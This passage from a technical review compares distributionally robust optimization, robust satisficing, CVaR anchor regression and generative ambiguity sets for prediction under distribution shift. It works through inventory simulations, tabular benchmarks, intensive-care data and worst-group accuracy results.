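At either rate, the radius goes to zero as the data accumulate. That suits sampling error, which also goes to zero, but a lasting shift does not shrink with more training data. Ignoring constants, a radius of n^(−1/2) is 0.01 for 10,000 cases and 0.001 for a million, so neither ball contains a target population at a distance of 0.3. Li and colleagues conclude that DRO with a shrinking radius protects against overfitting but not against shifts of any real size. Choosing the radius by cross-validation on the training data has the same weakness, because it picks the radius that predicts best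 in P. DRIVE allows a ρ that does not shrink, but its upper limit depends on the strength of the instruments, not on the size of a future shift.

### Bounds on the error in the target population

A few earlier results allow a fixed radius, but they bound the worst loss in the ball, not the loss in a particular target population Q. Li and colleagues bound the excess loss in Q, which is the predictor's expected loss there minus the lowest that any predictor in the class could achieve. They measure the shift by the 1-Wasserstein distance D between P and Q, which is the average distance that cases move under the cheapest plan. They assume that the data are bounded and that moving a case by one unit changes its loss by at most L. Apart from sampling error of the order of n^(−1/2), the bounds are

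ordinary fitting: L·D + (J_P − J_Q)

DRO with radius r: L·max(D − r, 0) + Λ_r + (J_P − J_Q)

J_P and J_Q are the lowest achievable expected losses in the two populations, and no method can change the difference between them. The penalty Λ_r is the most that the expected loss of the best training predictor could rise within the ball. The bound for ordinary fitting therefore includes the whole shift, while the bound for DRO includes only the part of the shift outside the ball, plus a penalty that grows with the radius. Once r reaches D, enlarging the ball only increases the penalty. Earlier bounds for DRO got worse with any increase in r, so they gave no reason to choose a positive radius.

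A smaller upper bound on DRO's error does not imply that its error is lower than that of ordinary fitting. The proof for DRO starts from the robust predictor's worst-case loss in the ball and adds L·max(D − r, 0) for the distance that remains. It then replaces the robust predictor's worst-case loss with that of the best training predictor, J_P + Λ_r, which is at least as high. With unlimited data, ordinary fitting chooses that best training predictor, so its loss in the target population is also at most J_P + Λ_r + L·max(D − r, 0), at every radius. L·D is a looser bound for the same predictor. Any advantage of DRO comes from the difference between the two worst-case losses, which the proof discards.

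In an example from the same paper, the analyst picks x between 0 and 1, and the loss is |1 − xz|. In training z is always 1, and in the target population it is always some other number a. Ordinary fitting and DRO at any radius below 1 both choose x = 1, so they have the same error even though their bounds differ.

### Robust satisficing

Li and colleagues also study robust satisficing, a method introduced in 2023 that has no radius. The analyst names an acceptable expected loss τ, somewhat above the lowest achievable on the training data. The method then finds the predictor with the smallest k for which

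E_Q[loss] ≤ τ + k·(distance from P_n to Q), for every distribution Q

The number k measures how quickly the loss can grow as the population moves away from the sample. If τ exceeds the lowest training loss by ε, the bound on the excess loss contains k·D + ε instead of L·D, and k is never more than L. In the example, ε = 0.6 leads to x = 0.4 and k = 0.4. The excess losses and their bounds are then as follows, with r = 0.5 for DRO:

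| Target value a | Ordinary fitting and DRO | Bound for DRO | Robust satisficing | Bound for robust satisficing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 (no shift) | 0 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 1.2 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.52 | 0.68 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.2 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 0.2 | 1.4 |

At a = 2 the bounds are equal, but robust satisficing has a fifth of the others' error. Its error is 0.6 higher when nothing changes and much lower when z rises far enough. If z falls to between 0 and 1, it does worse than ordinary fitting.

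For convex problems, DRO and robust satisficing produce the same family of solutions, so for each τ, some radius gives the same predictor. In practice, the choice between them depends on whether the analyst can supply a radius or τ. Li and colleagues cite a result that reliable learning under arbitrary unknown shifts is generally impossible, and they compare the methods under two kinds of partial knowledge.

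When the analyst knows the distance D of the shift but not its direction, DRO can use D as its radius. For robust satisficing, the analyst sets τ to the highest expected loss the ordinary predictor could have at that distance. The two penalties are then about equal, but the bound for robust satisficing keeps the term k·D, so DRO has the better bound.

In the other case, the analyst knows the direction of the shift, for example that demand will rise, but has to guess how far it will go. DRO uses the guessed distance as its radius and still guards against shifts in every direction. Robust satisficing sets τ to the ordinary predictor's loss under the guessed target, which keeps its penalty lower. Its bound is lower than DRO's if the guessed distance is at most a fraction 1 − k/L of the true distance. For example, if k is half of L, the guess has to be at most half the true distance. If the guess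 is accurate or too large, the bounds don't show which method is better.

### Two inventory problems

Li and colleagues tested this reasoning on a newsvendor problem, in which a seller orders stock before knowing the demand. The seller stocks two products, each with mean demand 50 and standard deviation 2. A leftover unit costs 1, and a unit of unmet demand costs 3 for product 1 and 5 for product 2. The seller can order at most 105 units in total, so guarding against a shortage of one product soon means ordering less of the other.

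An ordinary Wasserstein ball of any radius leaves the order unchanged in this problem. The adversary can raise demand far above the stock in a few cases, so the worst-case cost of every order is its average cost plus the same constant. Li and colleagues therefore restricted the ball to normal distributions with a different mean and the same covariances. The simulated shifts had exactly that form, so the simulations tested the choice of the set's size when much of its shape already matched the shift.

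When the methods were given only the size of the shift, DRO had a lower loss overall than robust satisficing across 500 random directions, and robust satisficing did worse than ordinary fitting. DRO ordered more of product 2 because running out of it costs more. This helped considerably when demand for product 2 rose and hurt when demand for product 1 rose. On average it helped more than it hurt, and the net benefit grew with the size of the shift.

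When the methods were given the direction of the shift, its true size was 16 units and the guessed size ranged from a third of that to four times as much. When demand rose mainly for product 2, both robust methods beat ordinary fitting if the guess was much too small, and robust satisficing could beat DRO. If the guess was too large, DRO did better than robust satisficing. When demand rose mainly for product 1, the robust methods applied their extra caution to the wrong product. DRO was then close to ordinary fitting for small guesses, and both robust methods got worse as the guess grew, robust satisficing rapidly. An analyst who knows the direction could instead choose the best order for the guessed target, but the simulations do not include this simpler method.

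In a second test, ten stores order stock in advance and can later move it between stores or place emergency orders at 30 per unit. Demand rises in a known direction by an uncertain amount. When the seller greatly underestimated the rise, both robust methods generally beat ordinary fitting, and robust satisficing cost less than DRO. When the seller overestimated it, the ranking of the methods depended on the price of advance orders. At 5 per unit, DRO's advance orders were so large that it did substantially worse than both alternatives. At 20 per unit, its orders were smaller and it could beat robust satisficing.

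### Shaping the set with past shifts

The set that anchor regression protects is an ellipsoid, because the method averages the squared shifts of the training environments in each direction. This average can be small even when a rare shift is large. Londschien illustrates this with two inputs. Nine tenths of the training data come from environments that shift the first input by ±1, and the rest come from environments that shift the second by ±3. The average squared shift is 0.9 × 1² = 0.9 for the first input and 0.1 × 3² = 0.9 for the second, so the protected set is a circle of radius √(0.9γ). The circle includes the rare shifts only when γ is at least 10. At that size, it also includes shifts of 3 in the first input, which never shifted by more than 1 in training.

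Londschien's alternative replaces the average with a tail average, known in finance as the conditional value at risk, or CVaR. For each environment e, let μ_e be the mean residual and σ_e² the variance of the residuals around it. CVaR anchor regression solves

minimise over b: (average of σ_e²) + γ · (average of μ_e² over the worst share α of the data)

At α = 1 this is ordinary anchor regression. With finitely many environments and a small enough α, the protected set is the smallest convex shape that contains the training shifts and their opposites (their convex hull), scaled by √γ. In the example, with α = 0.1 and γ = 1, the protected set is a diamond whose four corners are the training shifts. Its area is 6, compared with 28 for the circle.

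The smaller set leads to better predictions. In Londschien's model, each input is the sum of its shift, a confounder and noise, and the outcome is the sum of the two confounders plus noise. All the variances are 1 except that of the outcome noise in the common environments, which is 2. In large samples, the mean squared errors are:

| Method | Slopes | Error in common environments | Error in rare environments |
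| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OLS | 0.34, 0.34 | 3.22 | 3.17 |
| Anchor regression, γ = 10 | 0.09, 0.09 | 3.68 | 2.74 |
| CVaR anchor regression, α = 0.1, γ = 1 | 0.41, 0.14 | 3.45 | 2.45 |
| Group DRO | 0.34, 0.35 | 3.21 | 3.21 |
| Minimax regret | 0.37, 0.21 | 3.34 | 2.59 |

CVaR anchor regression beats anchor regression in both kinds of environment because it reduces the weight on only the second input. It still does 7% worse than OLS in the common environments.

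The gain depends on the shifts being irregular. If they are normally distributed, the ellipsoid is the right shape, and CVaR anchor regression is the same as anchor regression with a larger γ (4.4 times as large when α is 0.1). The slopes then have a higher sampling variance for no benefit. In simulations of three examples with irregular shifts or a misspecified model, a smaller α lowered the error with at least 1,000 training cases. Small environments are a particular risk because they can have a large mean residual by chance, which may put them in the tail average. At γ = 1, the set still contains only past shifts, their opposites and mixtures of these.

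### Why worst-group losses chase noise

In the table, group DRO's sensitivity to noise raises the error in the rare environments from 3.17 to 3.21. An environment's loss is μ_e² + σ_e², and under OLS the common environments have the higher loss because their outcomes are noisier. Group DRO therefore gives the common environments slightly more weight, although the rare ones have the large shifts.

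One response is to subtract from each environment's loss a reference value that does not depend on the predictor. Minimax regret subtracts the lowest loss that any predictor in the class could achieve in that environment, and minimises the largest difference. In the example, the lowest losses are 3.17 and 2.41, and the minimax-regret predictor's loss is 0.18 higher in each environment. Maximin effects instead subtracts the loss from predicting zero for everyone, so minimising the largest difference maximises the smallest variance explained. In the example, it gives the same slopes as CVaR anchor regression.

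Subtraction removes the noise in the outcome but not all the noise in the inputs. Suppose one hospital measures X with an extra error of variance s². A predictor with slope b then has an extra b²s² in its residual variance there. Since this term depends on b, subtracting a fixed reference value can't cancel it, and that hospital can pull the slope towards zero for all the hospitals. Londschien avoids this by averaging the residual variance over all environments. Whether averaging is an improvement depends on the analyst's aim, because a smaller slope would reduce the effect of measurement error at that hospital, and someone responsible for its patients may want that.

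Londschien also tried the method on New York taxi data, predicting the logarithm of a trip's total charge from distance, duration and other details. The training data were about 6 million trips from July 2019, with the 261 pickup zones as environments. The test data were 202,790 trips from April 2020, during the pandemic. Lowering α and γ together reduced the average error in the worst tenth of zones and kept the overall average error similar. This held for a linear model, boosted trees and a neural network, although the theorem covers only the linear model.

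This is encouraging, but the comparison matches settings by their average error in April 2020, which nobody could have calculated in July 2019. The protected set also came from differences between zones, while the pandemic changed the whole city at once. The theorem does not guarantee that the set includes a change of that kind.

### Learning the shape from data

Zhou and colleagues use held-out data to reshape the set. They start with a model that forecasts a full distribution for the outcome, and check where each held-out outcome falls in its forecast. If the model is right, about 10% of outcomes fall in the top tenth of their forecasts. If 30% do, the model puts too little probability on high outcomes, and the method shifts every distribution in the set upwards. With enough held-out data, the radius needed to contain the true distribution shrinks to zero, even if refitting the same type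 of model would leave a permanent error. However, the proof assumes that the held-out cases come from the population in which the decision will apply. Held-out cases from the training population correct the model's mistakes about that population but provide no information about a later shift.

Other researchers build the set from generative models, which learn to produce new cases resembling the training data. Such sets are attractive as a compromise between Wasserstein balls, which include unrealistic cases, and f-divergence balls, which usually include no new ones. *Adaptive Scenario Generation for KL-DRO Around a Learned Density Model* (2026) lists five designs in which a generative model serves as the adversary. Wen and Yang (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization via Diffusion Ambiguity Modeling*, used diffusion models, which turn random noise into realistic data in many small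 steps. Their adversary can change the model's parameters freely as long as its training loss on the real data stays below a limit. With Lei Fan, they applied the same idea to allocating computing resources for language models in *3D-Learning* (2026).

A longer study, *Distributionally Robust Optimization via Generative Ambiguity Modeling* (Wen and Yang, 2026), tested the method on forecasts of carbon emissions from electricity generation. The training data were 438 sequences from California in 2023 and 2024, and the 14 test sets came from other years and regions. The average squared error was 0.0163 with the diffusion-based set, 0.0288 with a Kullback–Leibler ball, 0.0342 with a Wasserstein ball and 0.0450 with ordinary training.

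Protection against a shift may explain only part of this gain. Adding diffusion-generated cases to ordinary training produced more than half of the total improvement, lowering the error to 0.0271. On California's 2022 data, the test set closest to the training data, the error fell from 0.0183 to 0.0047. Such a large gain under such a small shift suggests that the ordinary network had overfitted its few training sequences.

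The method also doesn't determine how large the protected set should be. Wen and Yang used validation data to choose a budget of 0.015. They found that a smaller budget kept the generated cases too close to the training data, and a larger one made the predictor guard against irrelevant distributions. An analyst with no data from the other regions would have had little basis for choosing that number. Training took 1,897 seconds instead of 143, mainly because of sampling from the diffusion model.

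Zhang, Li and Jin (2026), in *Generative Distributionally Robust Optimization*, raise a further objection to sets of this kind. A training loss averages over all inputs, so limiting it does not necessarily limit how far the outcome distribution can move for a particular input. They limit that movement directly, using a smoothed version of the Wasserstein distance estimated from generated samples. In their inventory experiment, this cut regret in rarely seen situations by 60% compared with trusting the generative model's forecasts. The user still has to choose the radius and a family of generative models that can produce the kind of shift that will occur.

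## Do robust methods win on real data?

A robust method may predict no better than an ordinary one even when its protected set matches the shift, so the methods have to be compared on real populations. The results so far depend heavily on how accuracy is measured. Robust methods have seldom beaten good ordinary methods on average accuracy in a new population, but they have sometimes greatly raised accuracy for the group with the least accurate predictions.

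### What makes a comparison fair

Gardner, Popović and Schmidt (2023), in *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift*, ran 100 tuning trials for every method so that none would benefit from extra tuning. They chose among the results using only held-out data from the training population, as an analyst without target data would have to. One of the WhyShift tests used target outcomes to guide this choice, but an analyst who had those outcomes could also train on them.

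The rule for choosing settings also affects the comparison. If researchers choose the robust method's settings for worst-group accuracy and the ordinary method's for average accuracy, the robust method's objective and settings both give it an advantage on a worst-group score. Readers then cannot tell how much of the gain comes from the objective.

A fair test also compares robust methods with strong ordinary methods. Comparing a robust network with an ordinary network isolates the effect of the training objective, but deciding whether to use the robust network also requires a comparison with boosted trees.

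Finally, a predictor can lose less accuracy between populations without being better in the target population. Suppose an ordinary predictor is right 80% of the time in the training population and 75% in the target, and a robust one is right 77% and 75% of the time. The robust predictor's accuracy drops less, but it is no more accurate in the target population and less accurate in the training population. Average accuracy can also mislead when the outcome is rare. If 10% of people have the outcome, a classifier that predicts "no" for everyone is 90% accurate but misses everyone who has it.

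### Average accuracy in a new population

TableShift contains 15 yes-or-no prediction tasks from public data on health, finance, education and voting. In each task, the target population differs from the training population in a recorded characteristic, such as school, region, race or type of health insurance. Gardner and colleagues kept only tasks where accuracy changed significantly even for well-tuned boosted trees, so robust methods should have room to help. Accuracy fell in all 15 tasks, by 1.25 percentage points for predicting income in a new region and by 34 points for predicting whether a student at a new school would answer the next question correctly.

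They compared 19 methods, including boosted trees, neural networks designed for tables, DRO with χ² balls, DRO over the worst subpopulation, group DRO, and methods that look for relations shared by several training populations. None of the others consistently beat the boosted trees in the target population. Where several training populations were available, some robust methods had smaller gaps in accuracy between the training and target populations, but mainly because they were less accurate in the training population. Methods designed for a change in how common the outcome is often did worse in both populations.

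Across all tasks and methods, accuracy in the training population correlated at 0.81 with accuracy in the target population. Training accuracy and the change in how common the outcome was together explained 99% of the variation in target accuracy. These figures may understate how much the choice of method matters, because they pool 15 tasks and some outcomes are easier to predict than others in every population. Within a single task, the most accurate method in training can still be a poor choice for the target, as WhyShift found for some pairs of states.

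Gardner and colleagues suggested that robust objectives might do better with stronger models than the plain networks in their study, although their own first attempts at this did not change the results much. Since then, researchers have developed tabular foundation models, which are trained on many tables, often synthetic, before being applied to the analyst's data. TabPFN, one of the best known, takes the analyst's labelled rows as input and predicts new rows without further training.

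Pretraining alone did not solve the problem. *Realistic Evaluation of TabPFN v2 in Open Environments* (Cheng, Jia and colleagues, 2025) tested TabPFN v2 on nine data sets from WhyShift and TableShift, using up to 50,000 rows of each, and ranked seven ordinary models on four scores. The average rank was 2.0 for CatBoost and 2.25 for XGBoost, both of which use boosted trees, and 4.25 for TabPFN v2. XGBoost was more accurate than TabPFN v2 under both covariate and conditional shift, though its lead was smaller under covariate shift. TabPFN-3 has roughly caught up. In a 2026 test that moved income predictors between US states, it and XGBoost both averaged 78.15% on a score that weights four groups of people equally.

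### A robust objective with a modern optimiser

Older DRO methods may also have done badly because of how researchers trained them. Many use simple gradient steps, while most neural networks now train with Adam or its variant AdamW, which adapt the step size for each parameter. Feoktistov, Ignashin and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Distributionally Robust Optimization with Practical Deep Learning Needs*, combined Adam with adversarial case weights in an optimiser called ALSO. Apart from a penalty on large parameters, it solves

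minimise over θ: max over weights π of { Σ πᵢℓᵢ(θ) − λ · KL(π‖π̂) }

where θ contains the network's parameters and the weights π sum to 1. The reference weights π̂ are usually equal. After each batch, ALSO raises the weights of cases with high losses and pulls all the weights back towards π̂. A larger λ keeps the weights closer to equal, so λ replaces the radius of a Kullback–Leibler ball.

Feoktistov and colleagues trained the same type of network with ALSO, AdamW and four older DRO methods on 14 tabular data sets, giving each method the same number of tuning iterations and averaging over 15 runs. They measured average performance on the test data, not performance in the worst group. ALSO did better than AdamW on all 14 data sets and had the best average score on 11. But most of its gains over AdamW were tiny. On the eight regression tasks, it reduced the root mean squared error by 2.3%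 for California house prices, 1.8% for weather and less than 0.5% for the other six.

The older methods did less well against AdamW. DRAGO and RECOVER each beat it on only one data set, Spectral Risk on six and FastDRO on seven. This suggests that the training procedure matters at least as much as using DRO. ALSO's lead may not come entirely from its case weights, because it adds to each gradient a correction that AdamW lacks. Feoktistov and colleagues ran AdamW with ALSO's settings and concluded that better tuning did not explain the difference.

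It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from handling shift. Feoktistov and colleagues chose data sets that had a large shift between training and test data, unbalanced classes or a few extreme outcomes, so ALSO may have helped with any of these problems. The comparison shows that a robust objective can improve the training of one network, but it leaves out boosted trees, so it doesn't show that the network is the best predictor for these data sets.

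### Anchor regression across intensive-care units

Some of the better evidence for gains in average error comes from hospitals. *Domain Generalization and Adaptation in Intensive Care with Anchor Regression* combines nine databases covering 400,000 patients in the United States, Europe and China. Its models predict circulatory failure within 8 hours, acute kidney injury within 48 hours, and the logarithms of blood lactate 4 hours ahead and blood creatinine 24 hours ahead. Creatinine rises when the kidneys fail.

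They used the database name as the anchor and treated six databases as a core set. To test on one of these, they trained on the other five. They used the remaining three databases only for testing, because they expected these to differ most from the core set. One came from a children's hospital in China, another included only patients with suspected infections, and the third had sparser records.

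Besides linear anchor regression, they tested anchor boosting, which applies the same penalty to boosted trees. Setting γ = 1 gives ordinary boosting, so comparing values of γ isolates the effect of the robust objective. Anchor regression's theorem does not cover trees, but trees predict constant values outside the range of their training data, which prevents the extreme predictions a linear model can make there.

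For creatinine, anchor boosting reduced the mean squared error by about 3% at the children's hospital and by about 1% on four other databases. The researchers report no such gain for the remaining four. Linear anchor regression reduced the error by 1% to 3% on three databases, including the children's hospital. For kidney injury, the area under the precision–recall curve, which measures how well a model identifies rare events, rose by about 4% at the children's hospital and by about 1% on some other databases.

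To judge whether gains of this size matter, the researchers asked how many local patients a hospital would need to train an equally good model. With a suitable γ, this number roughly doubled for anchor boosting on one database and for linear anchor regression on three. A 1% reduction in error can therefore help as much as doubling the local data. At the children's hospital, where the percentage gains were largest, a model trained on fewer than 100 local patients matched the outside creatinine models at any γ.

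These gains depend on choosing a good γ. The researchers held out each training database in turn and picked the γ with the lowest average error. This usually gave a value between 1 and 4, which they consider reasonable for the core databases but too small for the three unusual ones, where a large γ could help most. Choosing γ from the expected size of the shift is also difficult, because the best value depends on other settings. In the linear models, multiplying the ordinary penalty on coefficients by ten divided the best γ by about ten.

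The choice of anchor mattered less than expected from the theory. Diagnosis codes are poor anchors in principle, because staff usually assign them at the end of a stay, so the patient's condition influences them. Linear anchor regression with these codes as anchors could still improve lactate predictions on three databases.

### Accuracy in the worst group

The largest gains for robust methods come from a study that scores groups instead of the whole population. Kim, Jo and Chae (2026), in *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift*, adapted TabPFN-3 with DRO. For each new row, TabPFN gives every labelled training row a weight and predicts the outcome with the largest total weight. Training row i gets a weight proportional to

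exp(kᵢ · (u ⊙ s(u)))

where the vectors kᵢ and u represent the training row and the new row, and s(u) rescales each coordinate of u. Kim and colleagues retrained only the small network that computes s, which contains 0.016% of the model's parameters. The model's representation of each row therefore stayed the same, but the weights could change. In a simulation with two common groups and two rare ones, a typical case from a rare group gave only 23% of its weight to its own group before the adaptation and 56% afterwards.

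Neither version of the method receives group labels. One clusters the training rows within each outcome and applies group DRO to the clusters. The other makes predictions from several subsets of the training rows and guards against the worst mixture of those predictions and against small changes in the inputs.

They split each data set into four groups by outcome and a two-valued characteristic, such as sex, and repeated this for several characteristics. The mean score is the average accuracy over the four groups, weighted equally, and the worst score is the accuracy in the least accurate group. They averaged both scores over the characteristics and then over five data sets, covering income, bank marketing, credit default, online shopping and taxi trips. They also trained income predictors in one state and tested them in another, using Arizona, Massachusetts and Michigan.

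| Method | Five data sets: mean | Five data sets: worst | Between states: mean | Between states: worst |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary neural network | 72.1% | 44.7% | 77.2% | 62.6% |
| XGBoost | 72.9% | 46.0% | 78.2% | 64.3% |
| TabPFN-3 | 73.8% | 47.9% | 78.2% | 64.2% |
| Neural network, χ² ball | 70.0% | 47.8% | 73.4% | 60.9% |
| Neural network, group DRO on clusters | 72.7% | 62.9% | 73.6% | 62.9% |
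| TabPFN-3, group DRO on clusters | 79.3% | 72.6% | 78.5% | 68.3% |
| TabPFN-3, mixtures of predictions | 79.1% | 69.3% | 79.2% | 71.9% |

On the five data sets, the cluster version raised worst-group accuracy by 25 points over unmodified TabPFN-3 and improved four other foundation models by 15 to 22 points. Networks trained with χ² or Kullback–Leibler balls, or trained to protect the worst subpopulation, did little better than the ordinary network on the worst score, and one did worse. Hu and colleagues' theorems predict roughly this pattern for balls that can reweight every case separately.

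The comparison is somewhat uneven. Kim and colleagues chose when to stop adapting TabPFN by its accuracy in the worst cluster, but tuned the ordinary network for average accuracy and XGBoost for average loss. They also took the results for the unstructured balls from an earlier paper. TabPFN with ordinary training of the same small set of parameters is a closer comparison. Its worst-group accuracy was 47.3%, against 72.6% with DRO, so retraining those parameters does not by itself explain the large difference.

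Much of the gain may still come from the model simply predicting the rarer outcome more readily. Suppose 20% of people have the outcome, and a model gives one person a 40% chance of having it. An ordinary classifier predicts "no". But if a score gives equal total weight to the groups with and without the outcome, each person who has it counts four times as much as each person who doesn't. The odds become 4 × (0.4/0.6), or about 2.7 to 1, so "yes" is the better prediction. An analyst could get the same effect by lowering the probability threshold for a "yes", but Kim and colleagues' baselines do not include this. They did fine-tune TabPFN with equal weight on the two outcomes, which raised worst-group accuracy only to 48.4%. That counts against the simple explanation, but ordinary fine-tuning also hardly changed the scores, so the procedure may have been too weak to make a difference.

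The five data sets each supply both the training and test rows, and the shift comes from giving groups of different sizes equal weight. These tests therefore also don't try the model on a new place or period. The tests that move a model between states are closer to the problem a developer faces. In those tests, the robust versions raised the mean score by only 0.4 and 1.0 points, but the worst score by 4 and 8.

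### Where they gained, tied and lost

| Comparison | Change from training to target | Group or environment labels | Score | Result for robust methods |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gardner and colleagues | New school, region, race or other category | In 10 of 15 tasks | Average accuracy | No consistent gain |
| Intensive-care units | New database | Yes | Average error | Gains of 1% to 3% on some databases |
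| Feoktistov and colleagues | Mixed | No | Average error | Small gains for ALSO, mixed results for older methods |
| Kim and colleagues, five data sets | Equal weight for each group | Estimated | Worst group | Large gains |
| Same study, trained in Massachusetts | None, or a move to Michigan | Estimated | Worst group | Losses of 1 to 6 points |

Massachusetts is an exception. The cluster version lowered TabPFN-3's worst-group accuracy there from 77.0% to 70.9% and its mean score from 83.0% to 80.0%. The two scores had started only 6 points apart. In Arizona, where they started 18 points apart, the cluster version raised the worst score by 10 points. Across the five data sets and the three states, gains tended to be larger where ordinary fitting had left a larger gap between the scores. An analyst with group labels for some held-out training data can measure this gap before deciding whether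 to use a robust method.

Group labels help only if the groups capture how the target population differs from the training data. In TableShift, group DRO had labels for the training populations, but the target population was not among them. A new school, for example, may not resemble any mixture of the old ones. In Kim and colleagues' tests within a data set, every scored group also appeared in the training data.

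When the right groups are known, a simpler method can do as well as DRO. TabICL, another foundation model, reached a worst-group accuracy of 72.0% on the five data sets when given training rows balanced across the groups. Group DRO with the true groups reached 71.8% on a neural network and 73.7% on TabPFN-3. TabICL had the highest mean score of the three, at 80.1%. DRO has a clearer advantage when the groups are unknown, but its accuracy then depends on the clusters. The adapted TabPFN had a worst-group accuracy of 72.6% with two clusters per outcome and 61.4% with eight. Kim and colleagues attribute the Massachusetts-to-Michigan loss to a mismatch between the clusters and the groups used for scoring, because the loss shrank when they supplied the true groups.

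Inputs from the target population may also help. Guo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Analysis of Conditional Group Distributionally Robust Optimization with Cross-Entropy Loss*, used them to set the distribution of X to the target's, and minimized the worst-case loss over mixtures of the training populations' P(Y|X). In a simulation, this gave a lower worst-case loss than group DRO or ordinary fitting.

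The choice of method depends partly on sample size. When the training sample is small, a robust method may help mainly by making unstable estimates less extreme, as DRIVE seemed to do in the wage data. When outcomes from the target population become available, training on them soon becomes an alternative to the robust method. In the intensive-care study, the outside data were as useful as data from about 1,500 to 15,000 local patients for five of the six core databases, depending on the outcome. For lactate and creatinine at the children's hospital, they were only as useful as data from about 100 local patients.

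A hospital can also combine the two sources. The outside model worked best unchanged when there were very few local patients, but with more, it was better to adjust it to the local data. For boosted trees, the researchers kept each tree's branching rules and used local patients to update the predictions at the ends of its branches. Once a hospital in one of those five core databases had about 10,000 to 50,000 patients of its own, a model trained only on them did best.
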